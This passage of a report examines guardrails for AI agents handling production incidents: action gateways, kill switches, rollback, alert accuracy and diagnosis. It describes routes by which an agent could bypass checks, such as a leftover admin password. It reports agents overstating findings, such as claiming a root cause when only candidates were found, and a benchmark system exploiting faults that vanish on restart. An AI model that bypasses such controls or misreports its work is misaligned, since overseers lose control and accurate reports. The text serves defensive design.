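In He and Yu's design, the gateway, not the agent, holds the login for the load balancer and sends the command. If no reply comes back, the gateway can't tell whether the drain took effect. Repeating a drain is harmless because site A can only leave the load balancer once, but repeating "add ten machines" may add twenty. He and Yu have the gateway record the outcome as unknown, treat the grant as used, and query the target's state instead of repeating the command. Alibaba Cloud's request carries a token that makes repeating it safe. Any reserved capacity should stay reserved while the outcome is unknown.

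The gateway then has to measure whether traffic has left site A, whether payments are succeeding again, and whether B and C are handling the extra load. If it measured only the first, it would report success even if B and C were failing. Customers can set alarms on their application's health during AWS's rehearsals, and AWS stops the rehearsal and restores traffic if an alarm goes off. Malik's system checks for signs that the problem is returning for a set period after each change, and automatically rolls the change back if the checks fail. He reports that a small percentage of attempts were rolled back, and that all of these recovered within the time allowed.

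Rolling back a drain does not always help. If B and C are overloaded, restoring site A sends a third of customers back to the site where payments were failing. That is probably worth doing if one in five payments was failing at A, but not if all of them were. In that case the agent should escalate, and the company may have to turn some customers away to keep B and C running. Returning traffic has its own risks, so AWS checks capacity again for load balancers at the end of an automatic shift and leaves the traffic where it is if the check fails.

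A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically after too many actions or failures. Malik's system has one for each category of incident. If too many attempts in a category fail within a set time, the agent loses some of its autonomy for that category, and a spike in failures across all categories can restrict the whole system to giving advice. Google's older automation similarly stopped approving network switch upgrades when recent upgrades had broken some switches. A circuit breaker reacts only after failures, so it can limit a series of bad drains but can't prevent the first one or protect against a single irreversible mistake.

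Google also gives its engineers an emergency control, the "Red Button", for large and complicated outages. It lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act alone across the whole fleet. A pause can leave an action half finished, with site A removed from one load balancer but not another, so each action needs a safe point to stop. The control should also work when the company's network or login system is down, since that may be why engineers need it. It would be sensible to test it in a drill before relying on it.

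### Why the checks sit outside the model

These checks are deterministic, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Engineers can test a rule against hundreds of cases before it goes live and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. A language model might approve a request that it refused the day before. It is also a poor judge of its own plans, given how overconfident the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were about work by copies of themselves. Google also keeps the checks separate from the model so that it can replace the model without changing the limits on what the model may do.

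The idea is older than language-model agents. Perot and Schulman describe a Google service called SRSly, set up in 2009, which other automation had to consult before touching machines. Its interface was a single question:

Check(Entity, Intent) → (bool, string)

The entity is whatever the action would affect, and the intent is the proposed action. The service returned a yes or no with a reason. One rule blocked rebooting a machine that still had customers' virtual machines running on it. Another blocked anything that could disrupt web search if the search team's on-call engineer had recently received an alert. Such a service can be wrong too, and a single bad rule could block every repair in the company, so Google tested rule changes, rolled them out slowly and gave SRSly its own emergency switch.

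*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its rules are in plain language, and the agent itself judges after each step whether one has been broken. One such rule, against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, would be hard to write as a fixed test because it depends on what counts as sensitive. The method detected more than 90% of incidents across agents for coding, computer use and robotics-style tasks. However, the check comes after the action, which is too late for a drain at peak hours, and it may miss up to one incident in ten.

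A model's judgement is more useful as an addition to fixed rules than as a replacement for them. In Bindschaedler's simulation, the reviewing model cut harmful incidents from 24 to 4. It could reject a plan the gateway had accepted, but it couldn't approve one the gateway had refused.

Logs and tickets may contain text written by outsiders, so nothing in them must ever be able to authorise an action.

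These checks work only if the agent has no other way to reach the infrastructure. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes the gate between proposal and execution as a boundary that nothing may bypass. He and Yu list the routes an operator has to find and close, including direct programming interfaces, remote sessions, helper agents, and logins a program inherits from whatever started it. If an agent sends its drains through the gateway but still has an administrator's password in a configuration file, nothing stops it from using that password to bypass the checks.

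### Azure's locks and blocked commands

Google's agents choose from a list of permitted mitigations, whereas Microsoft protects Azure customers through the agent's permissions and a list of forbidden commands. The list blocks deletions, as well as every command for Key Vault, the service that stores passwords and encryption keys. Such a list can't block a harmful command that nobody thought to include. Microsoft also demonstrates a hook that customers can use to allow only an explicit list of safe operations.

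Azure's resource locks add a second barrier. If a customer puts a read-only lock on a load balancer, the agent can't modify it in any run mode. Microsoft says a lock applies to all users and roles, which makes it stricter than an ordinary permission. However, locks cover only management operations, such as changing a database server's settings. Microsoft warns that even when the server has a read-only lock, a program with access to its data can still change or delete that data.

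Locks also apply regardless of circumstances, so a read-only lock on the load balancer would block the drain of site A even at a quiet hour, when the drain is safe and useful. Without the lock, an agent in Autonomous mode could carry out both drains from the earlier example, because the safeguards Microsoft lists do not include checks on spare capacity or other actions in progress. Customers who want the agent to drain sites without human approval have to add those checks themselves.

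### What an undo restores

To undo a configuration change, the gateway needs a snapshot, a copy of the old state taken beforehand. Malik's system takes one before it modifies a network device. Waghmare and Sufi also require the gateway to confirm that the snapshot exists before the action runs. If the snapshot fails, the gateway should treat the action as hard or impossible to undo.

Restoring a snapshot can erase other people's later work, just as dropping the table did in Waghmare and Sufi's database test. It erased the later edit in all eight of their tests in which somebody edited a file after the agent had. A second procedure, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did, preserved the later edit in all eight tests but left the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out. A third procedure merged the versions. In the four tests where the two edits were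 in different paragraphs, it removed the mistake and kept the later work. Where the edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. An automatic undo should at least check for later changes before it overwrites anything.

A busy database keeps changing after a snapshot is taken, so restoring the snapshot erases the later changes. If a company restores its payment records at 3:20 from a snapshot taken at 3:00, it loses the records of twenty minutes of payments, although the customers' banks have already moved the money. Undoing changes is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with what the others have done in the meantime.

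Restoring a snapshot cannot recall a message sent to someone outside the organization. If an agent wrongly tells ten thousand customers that their payments have failed, it can send a correction, but some of them will already have paid again. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also counts deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the agent's software does not control that store.

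Few designs include a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system. A buyer whose vendor promises rollback should ask to see it done on a system that other people have kept using since the change.

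When no undo works, the company depends on its backups, so these must be outside the agent's permissions. Otherwise one mistake can destroy both the data and the backups. This is easy to get wrong on Azure, where an agent with the Contributor role on a resource group can manage everything in it, including any backups. If the company later adds another group to the agent's scope, the agent's roles extend to that group automatically. Microsoft cautions that files in a locked storage account can still be deleted or overwritten, so a lock isn't enough to protect the backups. Blocking delete commands isn't enough either, because an update that shortens how long backups are kept could also cause them to be deleted.

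It is safer to keep backups in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor the gateway holds, and on storage that blocks changes to a backup until its retention period ends. The company should also restore a backup regularly, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

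## Detecting a problem worth acting on

Google's action gateway checks that each action relates to an open incident, but a false alarm can also open an incident. If monitoring wrongly reports that payments are failing at a healthy site, an agent may drain traffic from it, and the gateway will approve the drain as long as the other sites have room. Operators who remove human approval from each decision therefore need to know how often the alarms are right.

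### From measurements to alerts

Monitoring programs collect metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as the payment service's memory use each minute. Logs are the text records a program writes as it runs, such as an error message for each failed payment. A trace follows one request through every service that handles it, and might show that a slow checkout spent nine seconds waiting for the payment service. All of this data has gaps. Zhao and colleagues point out that many systems keep only a sample of their traces and that combining measurements loses detail, so an average over a minute can hide a failure of a few seconds.

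The simplest detector is a rule with a threshold. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes how such rules work at a large internet company. Each rule has a query that selects the data, a condition such as processor use above 80%, a checking interval, and a length of time the condition must last before an alert fires. Requiring the condition to last five minutes filters out brief spikes but delays every true alert by that long, which is a lot for a service allowed only 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.

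A fixed threshold rarely suits more than one metric. In *Argos*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the same hand-written rule on two metrics. With the threshold set at 3, the rule's accuracy score (1 is perfect) was 0.99 on a metric whose problems were sudden spikes and 0.17 on one whose problems were lasting shifts to a higher level.

Google has this difficulty with cloud products whose customers run very different workloads. Malesevic and Heiser report in *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* that the company now also feeds measurements to learned models, such as the forecasting model TimesFM, and raises an alert when a service departs from its regular behaviour. But unusual behaviour may be harmless. For example, a detector that compares current traffic only with last month's can flag a successful product launch as a failure.

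Harmful behaviour can also look normal. Gu and colleagues describe a training job on 256 graphics processors that hung because of a network fault. The processors kept running at full load while they waited for one another, so the monitors showed busy, healthy hardware. A person stopped the job half an hour later. The remedy was a rule that raises an alert when every processor runs at 100% for more than 15 minutes, because utilisation normally varies during training.

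### Why language models do not do the constant scanning

At the company Yu and colleagues studied, more than 70% of about 200 systems each produced an average of at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. The team judged a language model too slow and too expensive to filter them, so it used a small specialised model that processes a minute's alerts in under 200 milliseconds.

Falling prices may weaken the cost argument, but language models also give inconsistent answers. Gu and colleagues ran an existing language-model detector ten times on the same data, which contained three real anomalies. No two runs agreed. Four runs partly found one anomaly, and a majority vote would have found none. Those tests used models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Current models would probably find more, but engineers would still want alerts they can reproduce when investigating.

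Gu and colleagues have a language model write detection rules in advance, as short Python programs that ordinary code then runs. Engineers can read the rules, and the same data always produces the same result. The model's first drafts scored an average of 0.129 on a public dataset where the best conventional detector scored 0.819. Their system, Argos, repairs the code, tests each version on labelled data and uses the new rules only to correct the existing detector's mistakes. The combined system's average score on that dataset was 9.5% higher than the best earlier method's.

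Yu and colleagues used a language model to propose improvements to alert rules that engineers had already written, such as raising a processor-usage threshold from 40% to 60%. Software tested each proposal on past alerts and rejected any that would have suppressed a critical one. Engineers accepted only 375 of the 1,174 proposals that passed. They accepted 81% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only 11% of those that added time conditions, such as ignoring a daily spike.

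Two-thirds of proposals were rejected, so a person should approve changes to alert rules even where the agent handles incidents alone. A bad rule may go unnoticed until an outage occurs and no alarm goes off, whereas a bad restart usually shows up within minutes.

### Grouping alerts that share a cause

One of the company's gaming systems produced 2.85 million alerts in nine days, while engineers recorded 138 incidents. That is about 20,000 alerts per incident. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes an executive of NeuBird AI, which sells an incident agent, as saying that some customers received even more, with millions of alerts a day.

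Many of these alerts had nothing to do with a fault. Scheduled restarts set off a burst of alerts every night, and engineers had written separate rules that checked for the same condition. To find such noise, Yu and colleagues add an artificial alert that fires every minute and train their small model on which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. An alert that is nearly always present is weak evidence that something has just gone wrong. The filter cut one gaming platform's alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, but it could also remove alerts about a real fault that nobody fixes for weeks.

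Fifteen thousand alerts a day is still about ten a minute, so software also has to group related alerts. It can look for alerts that start at about the same time in services that depend on one another. In the payment incident, it would combine the alerts for high memory, slow payments and repeated checkout requests into one. Zhao and colleagues describe COLA, which groups the clear cases by statistical correlation and uses a language model only for ambiguous pairs.

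Grouping doesn't identify the cause, which is the job of root-cause analysis. Repeated requests can make the checkout service look worse than the payment service that is at fault.

Mistakes in grouping faults into incidents are dangerous when agents act on the result. If the software merges two unrelated faults into one incident, an agent may fix one and close the incident while the other is still active. If it splits one fault into two incidents, two agents may respond to it, each unaware of what the other is doing.

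### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitoring system makes 10,000 checks a day, and 10 of them concern real problems. Its detector catches 90% of the real problems and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other checks. That produces 0.9 × 10 = 9 true alarms and 0.005 × 9,990 ≈ 50 false ones, so only 9 of the 59 alarms, about 15%, are real. Most alarms are false despite the low error rate because healthy checks outnumber real problems by 999 to 1.

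In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*r* × *p* ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of checks that concern real problems, *r* the share of those problems the detector catches, and *f* the share of healthy checks on which it misfires.

Adding a second, independent check that passes 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones leaves 8.1 true alarms and 2.5 false ones a day, so about 76% are real. Without the second check, the first detector would have to cut its misfire rate from 0.5% to less than 0.03% to reach that figure.

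The second check also raises the number of real problems missed each day from one to 1.9. About one of the 48 or so alarms it rejects each day is real, so it would be a mistake to discard the rejected alarms. An agent with read-only access can investigate them, and a person can review its findings in the morning.

### When an alarm triggers an action

An agent that acts on a false alarm changes a system that was working, whereas an engineer woken by the same alarm loses some sleep, finds nothing wrong and leaves the system alone.

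This can reverse the earlier conclusion that an agent should restart a program without asking. In that example, waiting for approval cost $15,000 and acting without it risked $250 on average, but the calculation assumed a real outage. If there is no outage, waiting costs nothing.

If restarting a healthy service costs $5,000, as a wrong restart did in that example, acting without approval on the first detector alone costs an average of 0.847 × $5,000 + 0.153 × $250 ≈ $4,300 per alarm. Waiting for approval costs 0.153 × $15,000 ≈ $2,300, so the agent should ask, although nobody could answer 59 requests a day for long. With the second check, acting costs about $1,400 and waiting about $11,400, so the agent should act without asking. Better detection can therefore justify more autonomy even if the agent itself has not improved.

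A false alarm can also cause a real outage when automation acts on it. During its October 2025 disruption, AWS brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully reached them. Health checks on working load-balancer machines then alternated between failing and passing, so automation kept removing the machines and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health-checking system itself, which triggered automatic failover between zones and took more working capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, the healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. AWS said it was adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

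Running the same health check twice would have been a poor safeguard, because the missing network settings could have affected both results. The 76% figure depends on the two checks making mistakes independently. If 20 of the 50 daily false alarms come from a measuring fault that misleads both checks, the second check confirms all 20, plus 5% of the other 30.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
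|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| With an independent second check | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |
| With a second check that shares a blind spot | 8.1 | 21.5 | 27% |

At 27%, acting alone costs about $3,700 per alarm and waiting costs about $4,100, so the second check has lost most of its benefit. An operator who assumed the checks were independent would not know this without recording whether each alarm was real and comparing the share of real alarms with the expected share.

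A second language model may not be an independent check. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents can agree because they share a false assumption, and recommend using different kinds of checks, including fixed validation code. For the payment service, a good second check would be a small test payment sent from outside the company's network, because it doesn't rely on the service's own measurements.

### Judging whether users are affected

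An alert needs an urgent response if users are suffering or soon will be. High memory use can wait until morning if payments are succeeding and memory won't run out overnight, but not if 2% of payments are failing. A service-level objective lets software make this judgement, though only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to measure.

User complaints can reveal problems that ordinary monitoring misses. Google's Detectr, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as a backstop to that monitoring, uses Gemini to detect outages from social media posts, support cases and product forums. It removes irrelevant posts, sorts the rest into categories, and clusters reports that seem to describe the same problem. It then discards clusters that look like noise and writes a structured report for the team responsible. The number of related complaints indicates how severe the problem is. Because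 complaining takes effort, few people report minor problems such as a page loading half a second late, which filters out some noise.

Teams in Google's Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search businesses use Detectr. Google credits it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total, but doesn't say how many outages Detectr found or how many of its reports were false.

In The Prodcast's *The One with Denia del Cid*, a Google engineer describes a tool that looks for signs of outages in support cases about the company's cloud data products. Before it existed, a problem could take a couple of days to reach the engineers, because their alerts didn't cover the unusual way a customer was using the product. Del Cid's team counts a success whenever the tool finds an outage before the usual alerts do, which it has done more than once. That is a sensible test of speed, but false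 alarms need to be counted too, because a tool that reported an outage every hour would often be first.

User complaints make a good second check because they don't depend on the company's own measurements. But they arrive only after users have been hurt, and a group of people could invent an outage to provoke a response. An agent should therefore investigate a cluster of complaints but drain a site only if measurements also show a fault.

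### Attaching the context

Google's AI Alert gathers facts about an alert before a person sees it. It has about two minutes, because any delay prolongs the outage. In that time it searches monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and dependency maps in parallel. It then attaches related anomalies, recent releases, similar past incidents and possible causes to the alert, with links to the source data. For the slow payment service, the most useful fact would be that a new version was released that evening.

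AI Alert is read-only, so a wrong suggestion can mislead whoever reads it but cannot change production directly. However, Google also passes enriched alerts to automatic handlers that can mitigate some problems, so a wrong suggestion could cause a handler to take the wrong action without anyone following the links.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a team at AWS that also lets an agent investigate alerts, on the service that carries requests from Kiro, an AI coding product, to the models behind it. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway through. A dispatcher program started an agent session for the resulting ticket. The agent had an index of 107 playbooks and could open the full text of whichever one matched, so the others didn't fill its context.

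The agent posted a diagnosis after 13 minutes and 35 seconds. It reported that customers were affected, narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity change, and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer replied with a one-sentence instruction. The diagnosis was fast for the middle of the night, but this is a single incident that the team chose to publish. It also took slightly longer than the total downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows per quarter, so a service with that target would need faster mitigation for a complete outage.

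An investigation can also correct the first estimate of who is affected. A week earlier, an alarm had suggested that another model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the routing record for its request and found that 96.5% came from two of the service's isolated groups of machines. A response aimed at the whole model would have disturbed many customers who had no problem.

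Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, so triage is mostly looking things up. That percentage is a weak measure of safety, because one harmful write can outweigh thousands of reads. The limits on the remaining calls matter more for safety. The agent has read-only access by default, and only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity, so the agent can't quietly close or downgrade a real incident. It increasingly drafts code fixes and new alert thresholds, which a person must review.

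The team stores engineers' corrections and loads them into every later session. At one point the software that collected these corrections accepted whatever text was pending, and unsuitable entries got into the store. The store needs the same review as code, because a bad entry can mislead every agent in the same way, and ten agents that agree may all be repeating the same error.

### Signs of poor detection

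Alerts that fire during planned work are the easiest sign to find, because an operator can compare a month of alerts with the calendar of launches, restarts and maintenance. Launches also cause real faults, including the payment service's memory leak, so it is safer to silence only the alerts that the work is expected to cause and to keep the ones that measure failed payments. Zhao and colleagues note that log formats also change between versions, which detectors may misclassify as a change in the system's behaviour.

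Missing data is dangerous because it can make a failed service look healthy. A payment service that has crashed completely sends no error messages, so a graph of its errors drops to zero. An agent that has just restarted the service might take that as proof of recovery and close the incident. Detectors should raise an alert when expected data stops arriving, unless there is a record that somebody shut the service down on purpose. Operators can test this by cutting off a metric on a test system and checking whether the agent reports the missing data or a healthy service.

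Gaps in monitoring also distort comparisons between services. A service with detailed monitoring produces more evidence of trouble than one with hardly any, so an agent may suspect the well-monitored service first. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing observations explicitly to avoid this.

When detection reports one fault as many, engineers get duplicate tickets, or tickets that close by themselves before anyone has found a cause. Del Cid's team gives other Google teams a count of the self-closing tickets to help them decide which alerts to remove. The Kiro team uses a shared record of escalations to avoid duplicates, so ten agents looking at the same incident file one ticket with the team responsible for the faulty component.

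Duplicate alerts can also make an agent too confident. If one broken sensor sets off nine alerts, the agent has one piece of evidence and should not treat the other eight alerts as confirmation.

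## Diagnosing and fixing an incident

An alert describes a symptom but usually not its cause. In the payment incident, alerts at three in the morning show the agent that payment calls are slow, errors are rising, memory is nearly full, and the payment service is receiving 75% more requests than usual. The cause is not too many customers paying at once, although the symptoms suggest it.

### Finding a query that separates the explanations

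At least three explanations fit. The service may have more customers than it can handle, the new release may be leaking memory, or the bank that approves the payments may have slowed down, so that unfinished requests pile up in memory.

The extra requests seem to point to a surge of customers, but the other two explanations predict them as well. Checkout repeats each unanswered request, up to three attempts in all. If a share *f* of attempts time out, each payment produces on average

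1 + *f* + *f*²

requests. When half of all attempts time out, that is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so 1,000 payments a minute turn into 1,750 requests without a single extra customer.

The agent needs a query whose answer depends on which explanation is true. Suppose the company has installed the new release at only two of its three sites.

| Explanation | Separate payments per minute | Memory at the site with the old version | Bank's response time |
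|---|---|---|---|
| Too many customers | Higher | High | Normal |
| Leak in the new release | Unchanged | Normal | Normal |
| Slow bank | Unchanged | High | Slow |

Comparing memory between the sites is the best single query, because only a leak in the new release predicts normal memory at the third site. Probability theory gives the general rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this result if the release is at fault ÷ chance of it if customers are)

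Suppose requests and errors rise together in 90% of leaks and 95% of customer surges. Seeing them rise together multiplies the odds of a leak rather than a surge by about 0.95, which barely changes them. If the third site's memory would be normal in 90% of leaks but only 5% of surges, finding it normal multiplies those odds by 18.

*Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to make this distinction. Palcuie works at Anthropic, keeping its Claude models available. The servers cache intermediate results for each conversation. When they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie asked Claude what had happened, it blamed a lack of capacity and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. Adding the lesson to its instructions solved that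 case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause again in situations the instructions don't cover.

Adding servers would be an especially misleading fix for the payment service. Each new copy of the program starts with empty memory, so payments would speed up and the wrong diagnosis would seem right until the new copies' memory filled up too.

Palcuie is far more positive about Claude's ability to gather evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. It traced them to requests containing exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period from the same template, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug and never called the team that handles account abuse. Newer models may be better at judging causes, and an operator can easily check this by replaying a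 few past incidents in which the obvious graph was misleading.

### Settling too early on one explanation

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts by agents to find the source of a fault in a simulated ticket-booking system. Ten combinations of agent and model each tried to diagnose the same 500 faults. The researchers had mapped how each fault spread from service to service, so they could check whether an agent traced that path correctly as well as whether it found the source.

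With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent Lu and colleagues studied most closely named the right service in 90% of cases. In 86% of its 50 failures, it misread what a measurement showed about the two sides of a call, which can make a service affected by the fault look like its source. In 54% it never tested the connection it blamed, and in 42% it blamed the service with the most obvious symptoms. In the payment incident that would be checkout, which reports an error every time it times out waiting for a response. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent made no comparison with measurements from before the incident. Lu and colleagues coded only the failed runs this way, so the percentages don't show how often successful runs contained the same mistakes.

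Another common error was to keep an early explanation after evidence had contradicted it. Palcuie noticed something similar when he asked Claude what had changed before an incident, and it would report that it had found the root cause when it had found three candidates. Agents also read their own earlier conclusions as they work, so a confident guess in the first minute can influence every later query.

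A simple precaution is to have the agent keep at least two explanations open and write down which result would rule out each. Lu and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, which checks that claims rest on retrieved evidence and then verifies the conclusion. It raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and set of faults.

Google's AI Operator reduces this risk by running investigations in parallel. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the agent draws on examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, written skills for particular mitigations, and the output of conventional diagnostic tools. It can start more agents to examine one part of the problem in depth. Engineers can read its reasoning as it works and redirect any step. Parallel investigations help only if they start from different explanations, since three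 agents that begin with the request graph could all recommend more servers.

Microsoft has built a different remedy for its cloud databases, described in *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026). Software read the records of more than 1,300 incidents and built a map of the problems, the steps engineers took, and how these led to one another. An agent searches this map for the next step and moves to a different region if it finds nothing suitable. On 61 incidents it had not seen before, the agent reached a mitigation in over 90% of cases. Its database queries only read data, so it probably identified the mitigation and left an engineer to carry it out. The map will also help least with new kinds of fault, because it is built from past incidents.

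An agent doesn't always need the full explanation before it acts. It can justify a rollback if it knows that the payment service is at fault and that the latest release is the likely reason. It would need to understand the fault's route through the system to decide whether checkout should also send fewer retries. The agents in the ticket-booking study reconstructed such routes poorly even when they named the right service, with average scores of at most 0.67 out of 1.

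### Restart, rollback or new code

A restart only mitigates the payment fault, because the faulty release keeps running. If memory then climbs by 2% of its limit each minute, it will reach the limit in 50 minutes. The restart is useful if the agent uses that time to prepare a rollback.

The rollback is also a mitigation because it restores service quickly, but it repairs the service as well by removing the unlimited cache from production.

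A rollback restarts the program, so payments would speed up for a while even if the release hadn't caused the slowdown. The agent should check memory use as well as speed. If memory use levels off under the old version, the release was probably at fault. If it keeps climbing, the rollback did no more than a restart would have, and the agent should reopen the investigation.

An agent that writes software well may try to edit the code instead. Limiting the size of the cache might take three lines, but choosing the limit and then building, testing and releasing the program takes time, and customers can't pay in the meantime. If payments are still slow afterwards, either of the two new versions could be the cause. By contrast, the company already knows how the old version behaves under real traffic.

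Sometimes a rollback is the riskier choice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that as AI speeds up development, dozens of changes may follow the faulty one, so a rollback would also remove any bug fixes and security patches among them. The old version may also be unable to read data the new one stored in a different format. Before rolling back, the agent should list everything the rollback would remove and check that the old version can still read the data.

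Feature flags, which turn one part of a program on or off without a new release, avoid much of this trouble. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example from the system that tests the company's code. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a flag that morning, and judged that the flag was safe to switch off. An engineer asked a colleague to switch it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal. If the payment team had put its new cache behind a flag, the agent could have turned off the cache and kept the rest of the release.

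In that team, Claude most often proposes a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Delayed tests do far less harm than failed payments, so the team usually has time to repair the code properly. Google also expects agents to write and deploy small patches during incidents when a rollback would remove too much. For the payment service, a patch makes sense only after the agent has ruled out both the flag and the rollback.

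### When the incident is over

Even once payments are fast again, the incident isn't over until the queues of waiting work have drained. If 8,000 payments are waiting, 1,000 new ones arrive each minute and the service can process 1,500, the queue needs

8,000 ÷ (1,500 − 1,000) = 16 minutes

to clear. If the service could process only 1,000 a minute, the queue would never clear, however healthy the program looked. Retries can have the same effect by using up the spare capacity. The agent may then have to make checkout retry less often, or turn some customers away for a few minutes.

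A rollback also can't reverse charges to customers. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for how agents recover when something fails partway through a task, includes a case in which a payment provider completes a charge but its reply is lost, so the program that requested the charge receives only a timeout. During the payment incident, checkout retries after each timeout, so some customers may have been charged two or three times, unless each request carries a token that lets the bank recognise repeats. Somebody has to compare the company's records with the bank's. The agent can prepare a list of possible duplicate charges, but refunds carry their own risks, so permission to restart a server shouldn't include permission to send money.

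An agent could reasonably close the urgent incident once the SLO is met, the queue has drained and memory has stayed level, and leave separate tickets for the duplicate charges and the faulty code. Without those tickets, the duplicate charges may go unnoticed until customers complain.

### Undoing a failed fix before trying another

First attempts often fail, and a failed fix can make the next one harder. Suppose the agent first doubles the number of payment servers and then rolls back. The extra servers have opened more connections to the database, which may now be slow for a reason that didn't exist when the incident began.

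Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system that reverses each failed fix before trying another. It has separate agents for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo, and ordinary software decides which runs next. Only the mitigation and undo agents can make changes.

The system measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

μ = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

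The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before each attempt, the mitigation agent records the state of the system and its score. It then runs a short series of commands and measures again. The change may stay only if the system has not crashed and

μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call this condition transactional no-regression. They prove by induction that the score is never higher at the end of an attempt than at the start. An accepted change can't raise the score, undoing a rejected change restores the earlier score, and reading data doesn't affect it.

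The proof assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands, which the researchers set at 20. To make undoing possible, their software replaces some destructive commands with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it, and rejects commands it can't make reversible. It also records the agent's changes and undoes them starting with the latest.

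These assumptions would be hard to meet in a live payment service. The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, but engineers and autoscaling programs also change the system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that state inside applications and interactions with outside systems can make a perfect undo impractical, and charging a customer's card involves both. The guarantee also covers only the score at the end of each attempt. In one of their examples, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. The other agents never work with the system in that worse state, but customers may well notice it.

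Undoing failed fixes made a large difference in tests. STRATUS, running on GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 mitigation problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults. It solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo. It needed at least one retry in more than 80% of the problems. Current models would probably choose a better first fix, making undoing less important for success but just as important for safety.

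On ITBench, a second set of faults, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. Chen and colleagues point out that this may not work in reality, where a wrong setting or a broken disk survives a restart. The payment service's leak would also survive a restart.

### Separating the agent that reads from the one that writes

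Undoing a premature fix limits the damage, but an agent can also wait for more evidence before it changes anything. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to action, and reports that STRATUS's early fixes sometimes corrupted the system and caused further failures.

AOI divides the work among components with different permissions. The Observer tracks the possible explanations and decides what to do next, but can't run any commands. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor can make changes from an approved list, and can request one more reading just before it acts. A fourth component condenses the results so the Observer doesn't have to process thousands of log lines. In the payment incident, the Observer could have the Probe compare memory at the three sites any number of times, with no risk that a diagnostic command would restart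 anything.

When both systems used GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved seven of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems and STRATUS solved three. That is a small sample, and Yang and colleagues have not yet tested AOI in production. AOI's Observer also receives condensed results instead of the original logs, so it can't detect a detail that the summary left out.

The same tests showed that fixing a fault and explaining it are different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the benchmark's basic agent, solved ten of the 13 mitigation problems but only two of the 13 root-cause problems. Yang and colleagues think it recognised which standard remedy suited the symptoms. That is useful during an outage at night, but it can also lead an agent to restart a leaking program every hour instead of fixing the leak.

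An operator could combine the two designs by having the agent gather evidence without write access, then make one change and reverse it if it fails.

### How many attempts, and how long to wait

STRATUS stops after nine retries, which is far too many to make on a live service without telling anyone. If each attempt takes one minute to carry out and five to check, nine would take 54 minutes and cost $54,000 at the earlier figure of $1,000 a minute.

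It is better to page an engineer as soon as the first attempt fails and let the agent keep trying. If the engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, the agent has time for two more six-minute attempts. A limit of three attempts therefore adds no delay, and the engineer can cancel the page if one of them works. The drawback is that the page may interrupt the engineer's night, so for a minor fault the agent could make all three attempts before it wakes anyone.

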